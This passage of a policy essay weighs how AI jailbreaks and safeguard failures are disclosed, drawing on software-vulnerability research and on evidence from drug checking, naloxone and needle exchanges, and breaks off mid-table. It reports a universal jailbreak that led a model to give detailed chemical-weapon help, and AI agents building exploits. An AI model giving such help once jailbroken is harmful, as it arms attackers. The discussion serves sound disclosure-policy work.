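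AI also finds flaws for defenders. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, and attackers had exploited 1.3% of them, about the same share as for flaws in general. In one atypical case, an AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups did so within a week.

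A public notice may now help attackers even if it leaves out the details. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch was available. One case doesn't show how often this works, but it suggests that withholding details offers less protection than it used to. The same could be true of jailbreaks, since an attacker could have an AI system try many variants of a technique that a report names but doesn't describe.

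On the other hand, AI makes secrecy less valuable, because attackers can find more flaws themselves. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a criminal group that used AI to build an exploit for an undisclosed flaw. Google called this the first confirmed case of its kind, although the group's errors probably kept the exploit from working properly. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, AI increases both the number of attackers who can use published information and the number who would have had it anyway, so it is unclear whether publishing a flaw now adds more or less to the danger than it did before.

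### Where the comparison with AI holds

The developer of a hosted model can repair a safeguard for all users at once, whereas attackers can exploit an ordinary software flaw for weeks on computers that have not been patched. Attackers can also download the patched software and compare it with the old version, but they cannot download a hosted model. Once the repair works, publishing the safeguard's failure should therefore be safer than publishing an ordinary software flaw.

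Companies have more difficulty confirming that they have fixed a jailbreak than a software flaw, since similar jailbreaks may still get through. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so a researcher who publishes it after only one company has fixed it could expose the others.

Coordinated disclosure is useful because it delays publication until a fix is available, but open-weight models have no such fix. At most, a delay would give the developer time to improve its next model. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure of software flaws did not increase total attacks, because attacks ended sooner as well as starting sooner. Publishing a safeguard failure in an open-weight model could make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner.

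Defenders have to repair whatever a dangerous capability could attack, because the capability is not itself a flaw in the model. Anthropic tried to give them a head start by restricting its release of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Garrity, Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from this programme, but only 126 had led to published CVEs by the time of his report, and attackers had exploited one. Garrity concludes that the danger was overhyped. The low number of CVEs could also mean that many repairs were still under way, in which case defenders would need a long head start. A dangerous capability in biology is even harder to prepare for, because there is no list of flaws to patch.

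The software studies also count something different from AI misuse. A successful exploit gets an attacker into a computer, while a successful jailbreak produces an answer that the attacker still has to use. Even if publishing a jailbreak multiplied attempts to use it, as disclosing software flaws multiplied attacks in Bilge and Dumitras's data, serious harm need not rise nearly as much.

### Why researchers struggle to report jailbreaks

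Coordinated disclosure requires somebody to receive the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI developers mostly fail to provide such a recipient. Both have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

Their first complaint is that most channels are closed to reports of jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for reporting problems with its models. He included evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

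OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents. A researcher who finds that a jailbreak also works on another company's model may therefore not be free to warn that company. Researchers who refuse to sign can keep quiet or publish, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many post their findings on the social network X.

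The developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to mark a jailbreak as minor, since they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. They may also have a reason not to reply, since legal scholars have warned that a record of known risks could help someone who later sues a developer for negligence.

Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though the programme doesn't pay for reports. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness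 to this outside pressure. The programme makes it harder to argue that developers need permanent secrecy in order to accept jailbreak reports.

### The developers' case and the proposed clearing house

Developers have a good reason to want some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before there is a fix, anyone can use it to get dangerous help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements address this risk, but they object to agreements that continue after the fix.

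Google's objection is more fundamental. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google does not consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried Google's tools and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot explain the technique that produced it, and get no acknowledgement.

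Google's reasoning counts somewhat against fixed publication deadlines. If a repair takes a year and the researcher publishes after 90 days, attackers have nine months to use the jailbreak. But it is not a good reason to refuse reports, because even a slow repair should start early. The forum jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues studied were short-lived, which suggests that developers of hosted models can block a known example quickly, but not that they can fix the underlying weakness.

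Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- limit confidentiality agreements to harmful answers and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and can warn governments and other affected developers at any time
- publish the criteria for grading jailbreaks, and let researchers appeal to an independent expert
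- accept reports all year round and for all serious kinds of harm
- share data on jailbreaks and ways to prevent them with one another

In the longer run, they propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearing house would check who was submitting a jailbreak, grade it by a common standard and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the researcher publish and pay a reward from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish how often jailbreaks were found in each model, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

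The closest evidence on such a clearing house is the study of vulnerability markets by Ransbotham and colleagues. Attackers exploited flaws handled through these markets later and less often than other flaws, although critics had feared that the companies holding details of unpatched flaws would leak them. This is mildly encouraging, but a store of working jailbreaks for every major model would be a far more attractive target for thieves than one company's reports. The clearing house's staff would also have to test the repairs, or the period of secrecy could end while variants of a jailbreak still worked.

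A small part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of flaws in AI systems to CERT/CC, which can pass them on. The tool still depends on developers choosing to engage with it.

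## Reading the evidence from drug checking

Software disclosure gives information to everyone at once, whereas in some public checks an outsider asks for a test and gets the answer. The best-studied service of this kind is drug checking, in which people bring in a sample of an illegal drug and learn what it contains. Critics say that it encourages drug use and supporters say that it saves lives, but researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of what clients do after they hear a result.

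### From sample to advice

*Drug safety testing, disposals and dealing in an English field* (Measham, 2019) describes the UK's first service to test drugs for the public at a festival. The service ran for four days in July 2016 at an event for 25,000 people, in an area where police had agreed to tolerate possession. Clients sealed a pill, or about 5 milligrams of powder, in a small bag, dropped it in a locked bin and received a number. Chemists behind a screen recorded each sample's infrared spectrum and compared it with those of known substances. They used colour-changing chemicals to identify heavily diluted samples, and washed ecstasy pills in solvent to estimate their content of MDMA, the usual active ingredient.

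About an hour later, the client came back to discuss the result with a healthcare worker. The conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and began with a scripted warning that all drug use carries risks. The worker asked about the client's health, medicines and other drugs, explained the result and its limits, and advised on doses and dangerous combinations. Clients could then hand over any drugs they no longer wanted for the police to destroy. Clients came in groups of four on average, so 230 consultations reached about 900 people.

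Fentanyl test strips are a simpler method. Fentanyl is an opioid much stronger than heroin, and street heroin often contains it. A user dissolves a tiny amount of the drug in water and dips in a strip coated with antibodies that react to fentanyl. Strips cost about a dollar and need no laboratory, but they don't show how much fentanyl is present or whether the sample contains anything else dangerous.

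A 2022 review found drug checking services in at least 28 countries, according to UNSW's *Drug checking services* (2024). Critics object that an official service makes drug-taking look acceptable and safe. Fear of a contaminated pill may deter some people, and a service removes part of that fear. The reassurance can also be false, because a pill can kill even if it contains exactly what the dealer promised, and quick tests in a tent may miss something. British organisers were sensitive to this objection. Measham reports that they preferred the name "safety testing" because "checking" suggested a checklist and because encouraging a crime is a crime in the UK.

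People debating drug checking often merge three questions: whether clients take less or take drugs more safely, whether people who did not use drugs start, and whether deaths in the population fall. The answers can differ. Suppose 1,000 people at a festival take ecstasy and 1% of them, or ten people, need hospital treatment. A service that reaches 200 of the 1,000 and halves their risk prevents one case. If news of the service also leads 100 more people to take ecstasy without having it checked, they add one case. Clients would be much safer and more people would be taking drugs, but there would still be ten hospital cases.

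### How clients respond to unexpected results

*The Implementation of Drug Checking Services for People Who Use Drugs* (Maghsoudi, Tanguay and colleagues, 2022) reviews 90 studies published up to October 2019, selected from 2,463 screened titles and abstracts. Most of the studies monitored what was in the drugs on sale, and only 31 examined clients' behaviour. Among those, 22 measured what people intended to do and 16 recorded what people did or said they had done (some studies did both).

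Most of the studies have weak designs. Seventy-nine of the 90 took a single snapshot or a series of snapshots, which makes it hard to tell whether a service changed anyone's behaviour. Thirty-six were conference abstracts or reports published outside journals. Maghsoudi and colleagues scored the quantitative journal articles on behaviour and service design for risk of bias but did not pool the results, so there is no overall estimate of how much behaviour changes. Individual estimates vary widely. The share of partygoers who said results had affected their drug use was 16% in a Dutch study from 1996, 50% in an Austrian one from the late 1990s, and 87% in a recent New Zealand study of only 47 people.

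The most consistent finding is that clients respond more when a result surprises them. *Drug checking services for people who use drugs* (2021), the journal version of the review, concludes that services appear to influence both intentions and behaviour, particularly when a test finds something unexpected or especially dangerous.

Measham's figures are among the clearest. About one sample in five was not what the seller had claimed. Of the clients who got such a result, 66.7% handed in more of their drugs, compared with 9.1% of those whose drugs were as sold. Staff received these drugs, so the figures don't depend on what clients said they would do. Self-selection is also less of a problem than usual, because everyone in the comparison had chosen to visit the tent. People who bought drugs at the festival were younger and more likely to have been cheated, so the two groups may still have differed,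 but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

But discarding a drug doesn't always prevent harm. Six of the samples sold as ecstasy pills were plaster of Paris, and four sold as MDMA crystal were brown sugar. Somebody who throws away plaster avoids very little danger and may then buy a real pill.

Clients of newer Australian services have also discarded drugs, but in different proportions. Australian National University's *Canberra CanTEST service changing drug behaviours* (2023) covers the first six months of a permanent service in Canberra. *Evaluation of the New South Wales Music Festival Drug Checking Trial* (Cairns, Raubenheimer and colleagues, 2026) covers a service that visited 12 festivals between March 2025 and February 2026.

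| Service | Samples with an unexpected result | Drugs given up |
|---|---|---|
| English festival, 2016 (Measham) | About one in five | 21% of clients handed some in |
| Canberra, 2022–23 (Australian National University) | About half | About one in ten samples |
| New South Wales festivals, 2025–26 (Cairns and colleagues) | 8.1% | 4.1% of samples |

The services define these measures differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But if surprises cause most of the change, a service will change clients' behaviour less where dealers mostly sell what they claim to sell. In Canberra, clients were four times as likely to say they would definitely not take a drug after an unexpected or inconclusive result, according to ANMJ's *Report finds Australia’s first drug checking site is changing drug behaviours*. In New South Wales, when a sample contained only something unexpected, 30% of clients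 said they would discard it and 37.5% said they would use less.

Most clients, though, learn that they have the drug they meant to buy. If checking encourages anyone to take more, it would probably be these clients, and the studies have much less data on them. Cairns and colleagues report that 96.6% of clients felt confident after their visit that they could reduce the harms of using drugs. This is good news if the advice was sound and they followed it, but false reassurance could also produce a high figure.

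Other recent work is about different questions. In *Final report*, Lilly, Barber and colleagues (2025) found that uptake of Queensland's services met expectations, which is evidence of demand but not of safer use. Turning Point's *Drug Checking Review*, which updates a 2022 review, covers service reports, evaluations and academic research, and assesses the quality of the evidence.

### Whether clients do what they intend

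Stated intentions would be more useful if clients were known to act on them. *Intentions, actions and outcomes* (Measham and Turnbull, 2021) reports a follow-up of people who had used an English service at three festivals in 2017. The drug researcher Monica Barratt, quoted in *New evidence of positive outcomes from festival drug checking* (Ratcliffe, 2021), says that clients' intentions closely matched what they later reported doing. According to the University of Liverpool (2021), clients said the service had led them to take smaller doses and be more cautious about mixing drugs.

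That is better evidence than an intention alone, but it still relies on clients' own reports of both the plan and the action. Clients who had kept to their plans may also have been more willing to answer. Barratt wants higher follow-up rates, direct measures of harm and comparisons with control groups. Measham co-founded The Loop, the organisation that ran the service, which is another reason to want independent studies.

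Non-response also affects evaluations done on the day. *Music festival drug checking* (Olsen, Wong and McDonald, 2022) reports that in an earlier Australian festival pilot, more than 230 people used the service and 158 completed the first questionnaire. People in a hurry to take their drugs may have been less likely to complete it.

### Fentanyl test strips in Vancouver

Maghsoudi and colleagues found only one study that linked clients' intentions to their health. That study, *Evaluation of a fentanyl drug checking service* (Karamouzian, Dohoo and colleagues, 2018), took place at Insite, a Vancouver centre where people inject their own drugs, supervised by staff who can treat an overdose. From July 2016 to June 2017, staff offered test strips to clients as they entered the injection room. Clients made 1,411 checks, and about 80% detected fentanyl.

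When a strip detected fentanyl before a client had taken the drug, 142 clients planned to reduce their dose and 249 did not. When it detected none, 7 planned to reduce their dose and 115 did not. Karamouzian and colleagues compared these groups with an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

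odds ratio = (142 ÷ 249) ÷ (7 ÷ 115) ≈ 9.4

The published odds ratio is 9.36; a ratio of 1 would mean that the result made no difference to clients' plans. Clients in the first group were about six times as likely as those in the second to plan a smaller dose (36.3% versus 5.7%). The odds ratio should not be read as meaning nine times as likely. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4.25 to 20.65, partly because only seven people in the second group planned a smaller dose, but even the lower end is well above 1.

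By contrast, the review cites an Australian study of 83 partygoers in which an unexpected result raised the odds of changing plans by a factor of 2.63. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.85 to 8.16, which includes 1, so the study alone can't rule out that an unexpected result made no difference.

Karamouzian and colleagues also found that clients who planned a smaller dose had 0.41 times the odds of an overdose, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.89. This finding is much less reliable than the one linking the strips to smaller doses, because it combines people who checked their drugs before taking them with people who checked afterwards. The two findings together therefore don't establish that the strips prevented overdoses by leading to smaller doses.

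The overdose rate was 14.5% among people who checked their drugs after use and 1.5% among those who checked first. Of the 120 overdoses, 113 involved people who checked afterwards, and some of them may have asked for a strip because they had just overdosed. Seven people who planned a smaller dose overdosed. Karamouzian and colleagues give this as 4.5%, which implies that about 156 people planned a smaller dose. The figures for checks before use already include 149 people with this plan.

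Nearly everyone who planned a smaller dose had probably checked first, although missing records make the count inexact. So the figure of 0.41 may mostly reflect the difference between checking before and after use. The overdose rate was 4.5% among people who planned a smaller dose, higher than the 1.5% among everyone who checked first. The study provides little evidence that checking prevented overdoses, though it doesn't show that smaller doses are useless.

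The link between finding fentanyl and planning a smaller dose is more convincing, but staff asked clients about their plans directly after the result, and some clients may have given the answer they thought staff wanted. Because the records were anonymous, it is also unclear how many of the checks came from the same people. Staff recorded only whether clients planned to reduce their dose or throw the drug away, so a client who decided to take more after a reassuring negative result would have been recorded only as not planning to take less.

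Few clients planned to throw their drugs away, and finding fentanyl made no statistically significant difference. Karamouzian and colleagues suggest that many were dependent on the drug, could not afford to replace it, and could not get a supply without fentanyl. Festival-goers are usually in a different position, so their disposal rates are a poor guide to what people who inject opioids will do. Only about 1% of visits to Insite led to a check. Clients may have assumed that their heroin contained fentanyl, and 84% of the heroin samples did.

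Interviews in San Francisco point to similar reasons. Recovery Research Institute's *Drug checking resources may increase safety, but ultimate impact is uncertain* summarises a 2024 study of 13 clients and 11 service providers and researchers. Some clients avoided buying drugs that contained fentanyl. Others preferred not to test, because they could not return the drugs for a refund and would go into withdrawal without them. Providers thought that checking could save lives but doubted that many people would give up a drug because of a test result. The interview study is too small to show how common these attitudes are, but it helps explain why someone might reasonably refuse a free test.

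### Whether checking encourages people to start

Studies of clients can't show whether a drug checking service leads people to start using drugs, because a person who starts after hearing about the service may never visit it. Measham argues that her service was unlikely to increase use much, since all its clients had already obtained drugs and either taken them or decided to. That is reasonable as a point about the clients, but the organisers did not advertise the service beforehand, so it could hardly have influenced anyone's decision to bring drugs to the festival. A well-known service might influence that decision.

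Murphy, Bright and Dear (2021), in *Could a drug-checking service increase intention to use ecstasy at a festival?*, tested the objection more directly. They asked 247 people at a festival in Western Australia how likely they would be to take ecstasy if there were no testing service, if there were one at the festival, and if there were a permanent one elsewhere. People did not report a greater intention to take ecstasy when a service was available, whether they had taken it before (212 people) or not (35 people).

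This counts against a large effect, but 35 people are too few to rule out a modest one. Even if none of them had become more inclined to take ecstasy, the true share of such people who would become more inclined could still be as high as 8%. They were also at a festival where most of those surveyed had taken the drug, so they may have had firmer reasons for abstaining than someone who had never had the chance. *Does providing pill testing at festivals increase intention to use Ecstasy?* (Murphy, 2020), the thesis behind the article, notes that even without a service, people could buy unreliable testing kits online. The survey therefore compared a good test with a poor one, which might make the difference smaller.

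An earlier survey is less reassuring. *Patterns of ecstasy use amongst live music event attendees* (Southey, Kathirgamalingam and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 760 people at a festival in New South Wales in 2017. When asked whether they would be more likely to take illegal drugs at a festival with pill testing, 32% agreed "a lot". This included 34.7% of those who had used drugs and 17.6% (roughly 21 people) of those who had not.

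The two surveys probably disagree partly because their questions were framed differently. Murphy and colleagues had people rate their intentions in each situation and then compared the ratings. Southey and colleagues asked how far people agreed that testing would make drug-taking more likely, which may have prompted agreement and left no way to answer that testing would make them less likely to take drugs. The 17.6% deserves some weight, but it is not a forecast that a sixth of non-users would start. Neither survey measured what people did when a real service opened.

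The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction's *Drug Checking* (2024) states flatly that checking does not encourage or increase drug use. It cites four works: two festival surveys about hypothetical tests, including the one by Murphy and colleagues; a background paper; and a 2011 study of Zurich's service. According to Southey and colleagues, the Zurich study found no increase in how often people took most party drugs. These works support the weaker claim that researchers have looked for an increase and have not found a clear one.

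Comparisons between clients and other partygoers don't show whether checking increases drug use either. In three European studies in the review by Maghsoudi and colleagues, clients took ecstasy more often than people who did not use the services. Checking may have encouraged them, but frequent users also have more drugs to check. In one of the three, more frequent use of the services was associated with less frequent ecstasy use, but the cause is equally unclear.

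National figures avoid the problem of who chooses to attend. Measham reports no evidence that drug use, first-time use or deaths have risen in European countries with checking services compared with those without. In the Netherlands, which has had a national system since 1992, drug use and deaths have stayed fairly stable. But countries with services may differ in policing, treatment and attitudes to drugs, and surveys can miss fairly large changes. Suppose 3% of people take ecstasy in a country that surveys 10,000 people before a service opens and another 10,000 afterwards. The share would have to rise to about 3.5%, or a sixth more users, before researchers could be reasonably sure that the rise was not due to chance.

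Some drug checking services have existed long enough that a very large increase in drug use would probably have shown up by now, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Dealers who use the results

Dealers can also learn from drug checking. In *Music festival attendees’ illicit drug use, knowledge and practices*, Day, Criss and colleagues (2018) surveyed 642 people at an Australian festival, and 68.6% agreed at least somewhat that sellers might use checking for quality control. Day and colleagues point out that a dealer might make sure that a product contains nothing unintended, which could protect customers, or might use a good result to advertise its strength, which could increase sales and overdoses.

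Some American services try to prevent such advertising by reporting the ratio of substances in a sample instead of the amount of each. Many European services refuse to test pills for obvious dealers, whom they presumably recognise by repeated visits and large numbers of samples. A dealer could get round this by sending somebody else, but refusing everyone who brings a sample for another person could turn away many ordinary clients. Maghsoudi and colleagues cite three studies that looked at whom partygoers check drugs for, and in two of them the majority did so both for themselves and for others. *Third party drug checking* describes a service in Victoria, Canada, that instead asks clients whether a check is for themselves, for others or "to sell", and lets them skip the question.

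Measham's study shows how results can reach dealers indirectly. Two clients planned to return their drugs to the dealer and complain about the contents or ask for a refund. Measham calls this a feedback loop, but does not establish how many dealers brought in samples themselves. In San Francisco, some clients had tested drugs in front of the seller, and one client who also sold drugs wanted to know exactly what was in them.

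Pressure of this kind might improve the drugs on sale. Services in Berlin and Switzerland reported that pills increasingly matched what buyers expected. But Measham notes that the purity of most illegal drugs in the UK rose from about 2010, six years before the festival service opened, so the market can change in the same direction without testing. Purer drugs are also not always safer, because a stronger pill makes it easier to take too much.

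Clients may also sell the drugs they have had checked. In a 2017 American study of 81 young drug users, 10% sold a drug after a test had found fentanyl in it, the same share as threw it away. If the buyers did not know about the fentanyl, the sale only passed the danger on to them. A study that recorded only the original client's behaviour would count the sale as a success.

### Deaths and hospital admissions

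In 2015, 19 people from the festival Measham studied went to hospital with drug-related problems. In 2016, when the drug-checking service opened, only one did. The service may well have contributed to this 95% fall, but there was no comparison festival, and Measham says the pilot could not establish how much of the fall was due to testing. *Drug safety testing, disposals and dealing in an English field*, an independent commentary from Drug and Alcohol Findings, also cautions that other factors could have influenced the figures.

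Paramedics may have become more confident about treating people at the festival, which could reduce hospital admissions even if just as many people became ill. Staff may also have changed how they classified patients. Total admissions fell only from 59 to 50, and admissions not recorded as drug-related rose from 40 to 49. That rise could be chance, but Measham mentions that festival medical data do not always separate drug-related cases from others.

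Nobody died from drugs at the festival that year, but this is weak evidence that testing prevented deaths, because most festivals have no drug deaths in a given year. The UK recorded six across all its festivals in 2016, the highest number ever. If testing at every festival had halved that number the next year, the drop of three would have been no larger than the typical chance variation between two such counts (√(6 + 3) = 3).

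A public warning can reach far more people than a consultation, including people who never use the checking service. In December 2014, the Dutch service found PMMA, a dangerous substance, in pink pills with a Superman logo. The authorities issued a warning on national television, and nobody in the Netherlands died from the pills. Within a fortnight of the warning, four people died after taking similar pills in the UK, which had no national testing service. Checking plausibly saved lives in the Netherlands, but this is a single case, and more of the pills may have been on sale in the UK.

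Consultations alone reach too few people to have much effect on national death rates. At the 12 New South Wales festivals, 1,846 people used the service out of a combined attendance of 311,769, or about 0.6%. The Recovery Research Institute concludes that American services cannot yet affect population-wide overdose rates because they reach too few drug users. The Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction states that checking reduces overdoses, and the NZ Drug Foundation's *What we saw at drug checking in 2025* says checking saves lives. The foundation, which runs clinics itself, may be right, but counts of clients and samples can't establish how many people would have died without the clinics.

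Better evidence would require comparison groups, which are hard to set up. Drug and Alcohol Findings points out that clients pass on advice to their friends. If researchers compared clients with other people at the same festival, some of the comparison group would have benefited too, and the service would look less effective than it was. Comparing whole festivals avoids this problem. Cairns and colleagues compared medical events at the New South Wales festivals with those at the same festivals one and two years earlier, where records existed. Using two earlier years reduces the influence of a single unusual one, but the weather and the drugs in circulation change from year to year. Randomly choosing which festivals get the service would deal with these differences, but detecting an effect on deaths would take a great many festivals.

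## Testing whether the lessons of harm-reduction services carry over

Drug checking is one of several services that try to make drug use less dangerous without ending it. Its critics predict that people who feel safer will take more drugs or take them more recklessly, and critics of overdose antidotes, needle exchanges and supervised injection rooms have made much the same prediction. Economists have tested it with data from whole states and counties, which can include people who start using drugs as well as the services' existing clients. They disagree about the results, and even if they agreed, the results might not apply to people who want to do harm with AI.

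### How researchers look for risk compensation

Risk compensation, which economists usually call moral hazard, means taking more risk because a measure has made an activity seem safer. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers with seat belts would drive less carefully and so lose some of the benefit. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) summarises later research, in which the effect varied widely. Seat belts led to little extra risk-taking compared with the safety they added, but car insurance caused a large increase in traffic deaths, and treating people with HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners.

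Risk compensation cancels the benefit of a measure only if people respond strongly enough:

deaths = number of uses × risk of death per use

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses. If it cut the risk of death per use by 20%, opioid use would have to rise by 25% to bring deaths back to where they were (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If use rose by less than that, naloxone would still save lives despite some risk compensation.

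Researchers can rarely choose at random which states get a law, but they can make use of the fact that states pass laws, and counties open services, at different times. Suppose that overdose deaths rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 people in counties that open a service, and from 8 to 11 in counties that don't. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises:

(15 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 2 deaths per 100,000

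Staggered opening dates make the estimate more convincing, because a national change in one year would not coincide with every opening. But the method assumes that, without the service, deaths would have risen by the same amount in both groups. If they would instead have risen by the same percentage, deaths in the counties with the service would have risen 37.5% anyway, as in the comparison counties, reaching 13.75. The estimated effect then falls to 1.25.

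### Laws that widened access to naloxone

During the 2010s, American states made naloxone easier to get, for example by letting pharmacists supply it without an individual prescription. Doleac and Mukherjee compared cities before and after these laws. Their 2018 draft reported that opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15% and opioid-related theft by 30%, while deaths did not change overall but rose by 14% in the Midwest. The final version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), keeps the main findings but adds that naloxone has a clear and important role in reducing harm.

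Even if these figures are right, risk compensation may not be the cause. Some people saved by naloxone continue to use drugs, which adds to emergency visits and thefts without anyone becoming more reckless. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledge that they cannot separate the two causes. Notes on Liberty quotes another explanation from Alex Gertner, then a doctoral student in North Carolina. People who receive naloxone are usually advised to seek medical care, so emergency visits can rise without any increase in overdoses.

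Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, makes more basic criticisms. He could not verify the source of the study's Google search data, and he thinks some of its dates for the laws are wrong and its statistical tests are invalid. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that hospital data were missing for some quarters in 15 states and did not match the original study in another 10. When Alexeev corrected the problems, he found no increase in emergency admissions, which he described to Filter as "a very precise zero". He also could not reproduce the theft figures from the public data, so that finding is unsupported, but this doesn't prove that theft stayed the same.

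Studies of deaths disagree too. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, linked naloxone laws to 9–11% fewer opioid deaths and found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. Their data ended in 2014, and Doleac and Mukherjee object that most states passed their laws that year or later.

The form of naloxone on sale may explain part of the disagreement. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025) summarises work by Peet, Powell and Pacula on laws that let pharmacists dispense it. Before a nasal spray arrived in 2016, these laws added only 1.4 pharmacy claims for naloxone per 100,000 residents each quarter, and deaths did not change. Laws passed after the spray arrived added 12.7 claims and reduced deaths from heroin and other non-synthetic opioids by 39%, though not deaths from fentanyl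 and similar drugs.

In a city of a million people, the early laws would therefore have produced about 14 extra pharmacy claims for naloxone a quarter. That seems far too few to raise opioid-related theft by 30%. But people also got naloxone from community programmes, and one in Baltimore went from handing out about 500 kits a year to more than 9,000 in 2016.

Researchers who follow individuals have found little sign of risk compensation. Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues (2022), in *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, reviewed seven studies of people given take-home naloxone. Five measured heroin use, and none of those found an increase.

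*Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The study followed 189 people in Melbourne through interviews over several years. Participants injected an average of 10.0 times a week in interviews before the training and 12.9 times in those afterwards, which looks like risk compensation. But when the researchers compared each person with their own earlier interviews, and adjusted for changes in things like housing and treatment, they estimated a 9% decrease. The plausible range runs from a 31% decrease to a 20% increase, so the study can't rule out a moderate rise.

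Some people probably do take more risks. *Expanding Naloxone Accessibility* (2025) quotes the psychiatrist Sally Satel, who occasionally heard from patients that they regarded naloxone as insurance. But naloxone can bring on withdrawal, and Colledge-Frisby and colleagues note that people who inject drugs are typically reluctant to use it. The evidence for large risk compensation is weak, though a small effect remains possible.

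### Needle exchanges and the arrival of fentanyl

Needle exchanges supply sterile syringes so that people don't share used ones and pass on HIV. Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction Service Programs / Syringe Service Programs / Needle Exchange Programs* quotes the public health consensus that nearly 30 years of research shows no increase in drug use or crime. In *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, Packham (2022) objects that much of this research dates from the AIDS crisis and relies on small samples and drug users' own reports. She compared 79 American counties where 86 exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none.

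New HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2% after a syringe exchange opened, but opioid deaths rose by 21.6%, which Packham estimates is two to three more deaths per county each year. She suggests that free supplies make injecting cheaper and that an exchange gives drug users a place to meet and hear about other drugs. She had no direct measure of drug use in the counties, so this explanation is less certain than the rise in deaths.

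Packham's finding on deaths is statistically stronger than her finding on HIV. She ran 105 versions of the analysis with different samples, comparison groups and assumptions about the shape of the trend. The estimate for opioid deaths was positive in all of them and significant at the 5% level in 76. The estimate for HIV was negative in 95, but only 24 were significant, even at the looser 10% level. A newer method, designed for services that open at different times, also gave a 17.8% rise in opioid deaths.

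Fentanyl is harder to rule out as the cause. It reached the United States in 2013, midway through the study, and the counties that opened exchanges already had higher opioid death rates, so deaths might have risen faster there anyway. Packham allowed for changes that affected a whole state in a given year, and also tried bordering counties as the comparison group, but fentanyl could still have reached particular towns first. The effect was largest where exchanges opened after fentanyl arrived. This could mean that exchanges encouraged people to inject a deadlier drug, or that fentanyl caused the extra deaths by itself. McKenna states a broader objection in her title, *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real World Drug Environments*.

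### Supervised consumption sites

Vancouver's Insite, which opened in 2003, was North America's first official supervised consumption site. Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues (2025) report in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* that staff at Canada's federally approved sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024, with no deaths on the premises. The paper reviews six Canadian studies to examine whether deaths also fell in the surrounding population.

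The two studies with comparison groups found no significant difference across whole provinces. Some local results were much better. For example, overdose deaths fell by 67% within 500 metres of Toronto's sites, although Gariépy and colleagues rate that study at high risk of bias.

None of this looks like strong risk compensation, which should have increased deaths. But in Ontario, less than 1% of risky drug use takes place at the sites, so provincial totals would hardly change whether the sites helped or harmed their clients. In Red Deer, Alberta, which provides a smaller test, deaths barely changed after a site opened, and Western Standard's *Calgary's only supervised consumption site closes* cites a 2026 study that found no increase after the Red Deer site closed.

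Findings can also depend on when researchers measure. *Toronto’s Supervised Consumption Sites and Local Crime* (Panagiotoglou, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found that break-ins increased immediately after sites opened and then declined month by month. A study of only the first few months would have confirmed critics' fears that the sites would increase crime.

### Why the comparison fails for attackers

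All these services make drug use less dangerous for the user. A public check of an AI model does not make an attack safer for the attacker, except that a ranking may help some attackers avoid failed attempts that could get them caught. Risk compensation in the strict sense therefore hardly applies to attackers. A test result mainly changes their estimate of whether an attack would work, and the studies of naloxone and needle exchanges did not examine that kind of effect.

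Drug checking is a closer comparison because it also provides information. How close depends on who reads the result:

| | Drug checking | AI check read by an attacker | AI check read by an organisation choosing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
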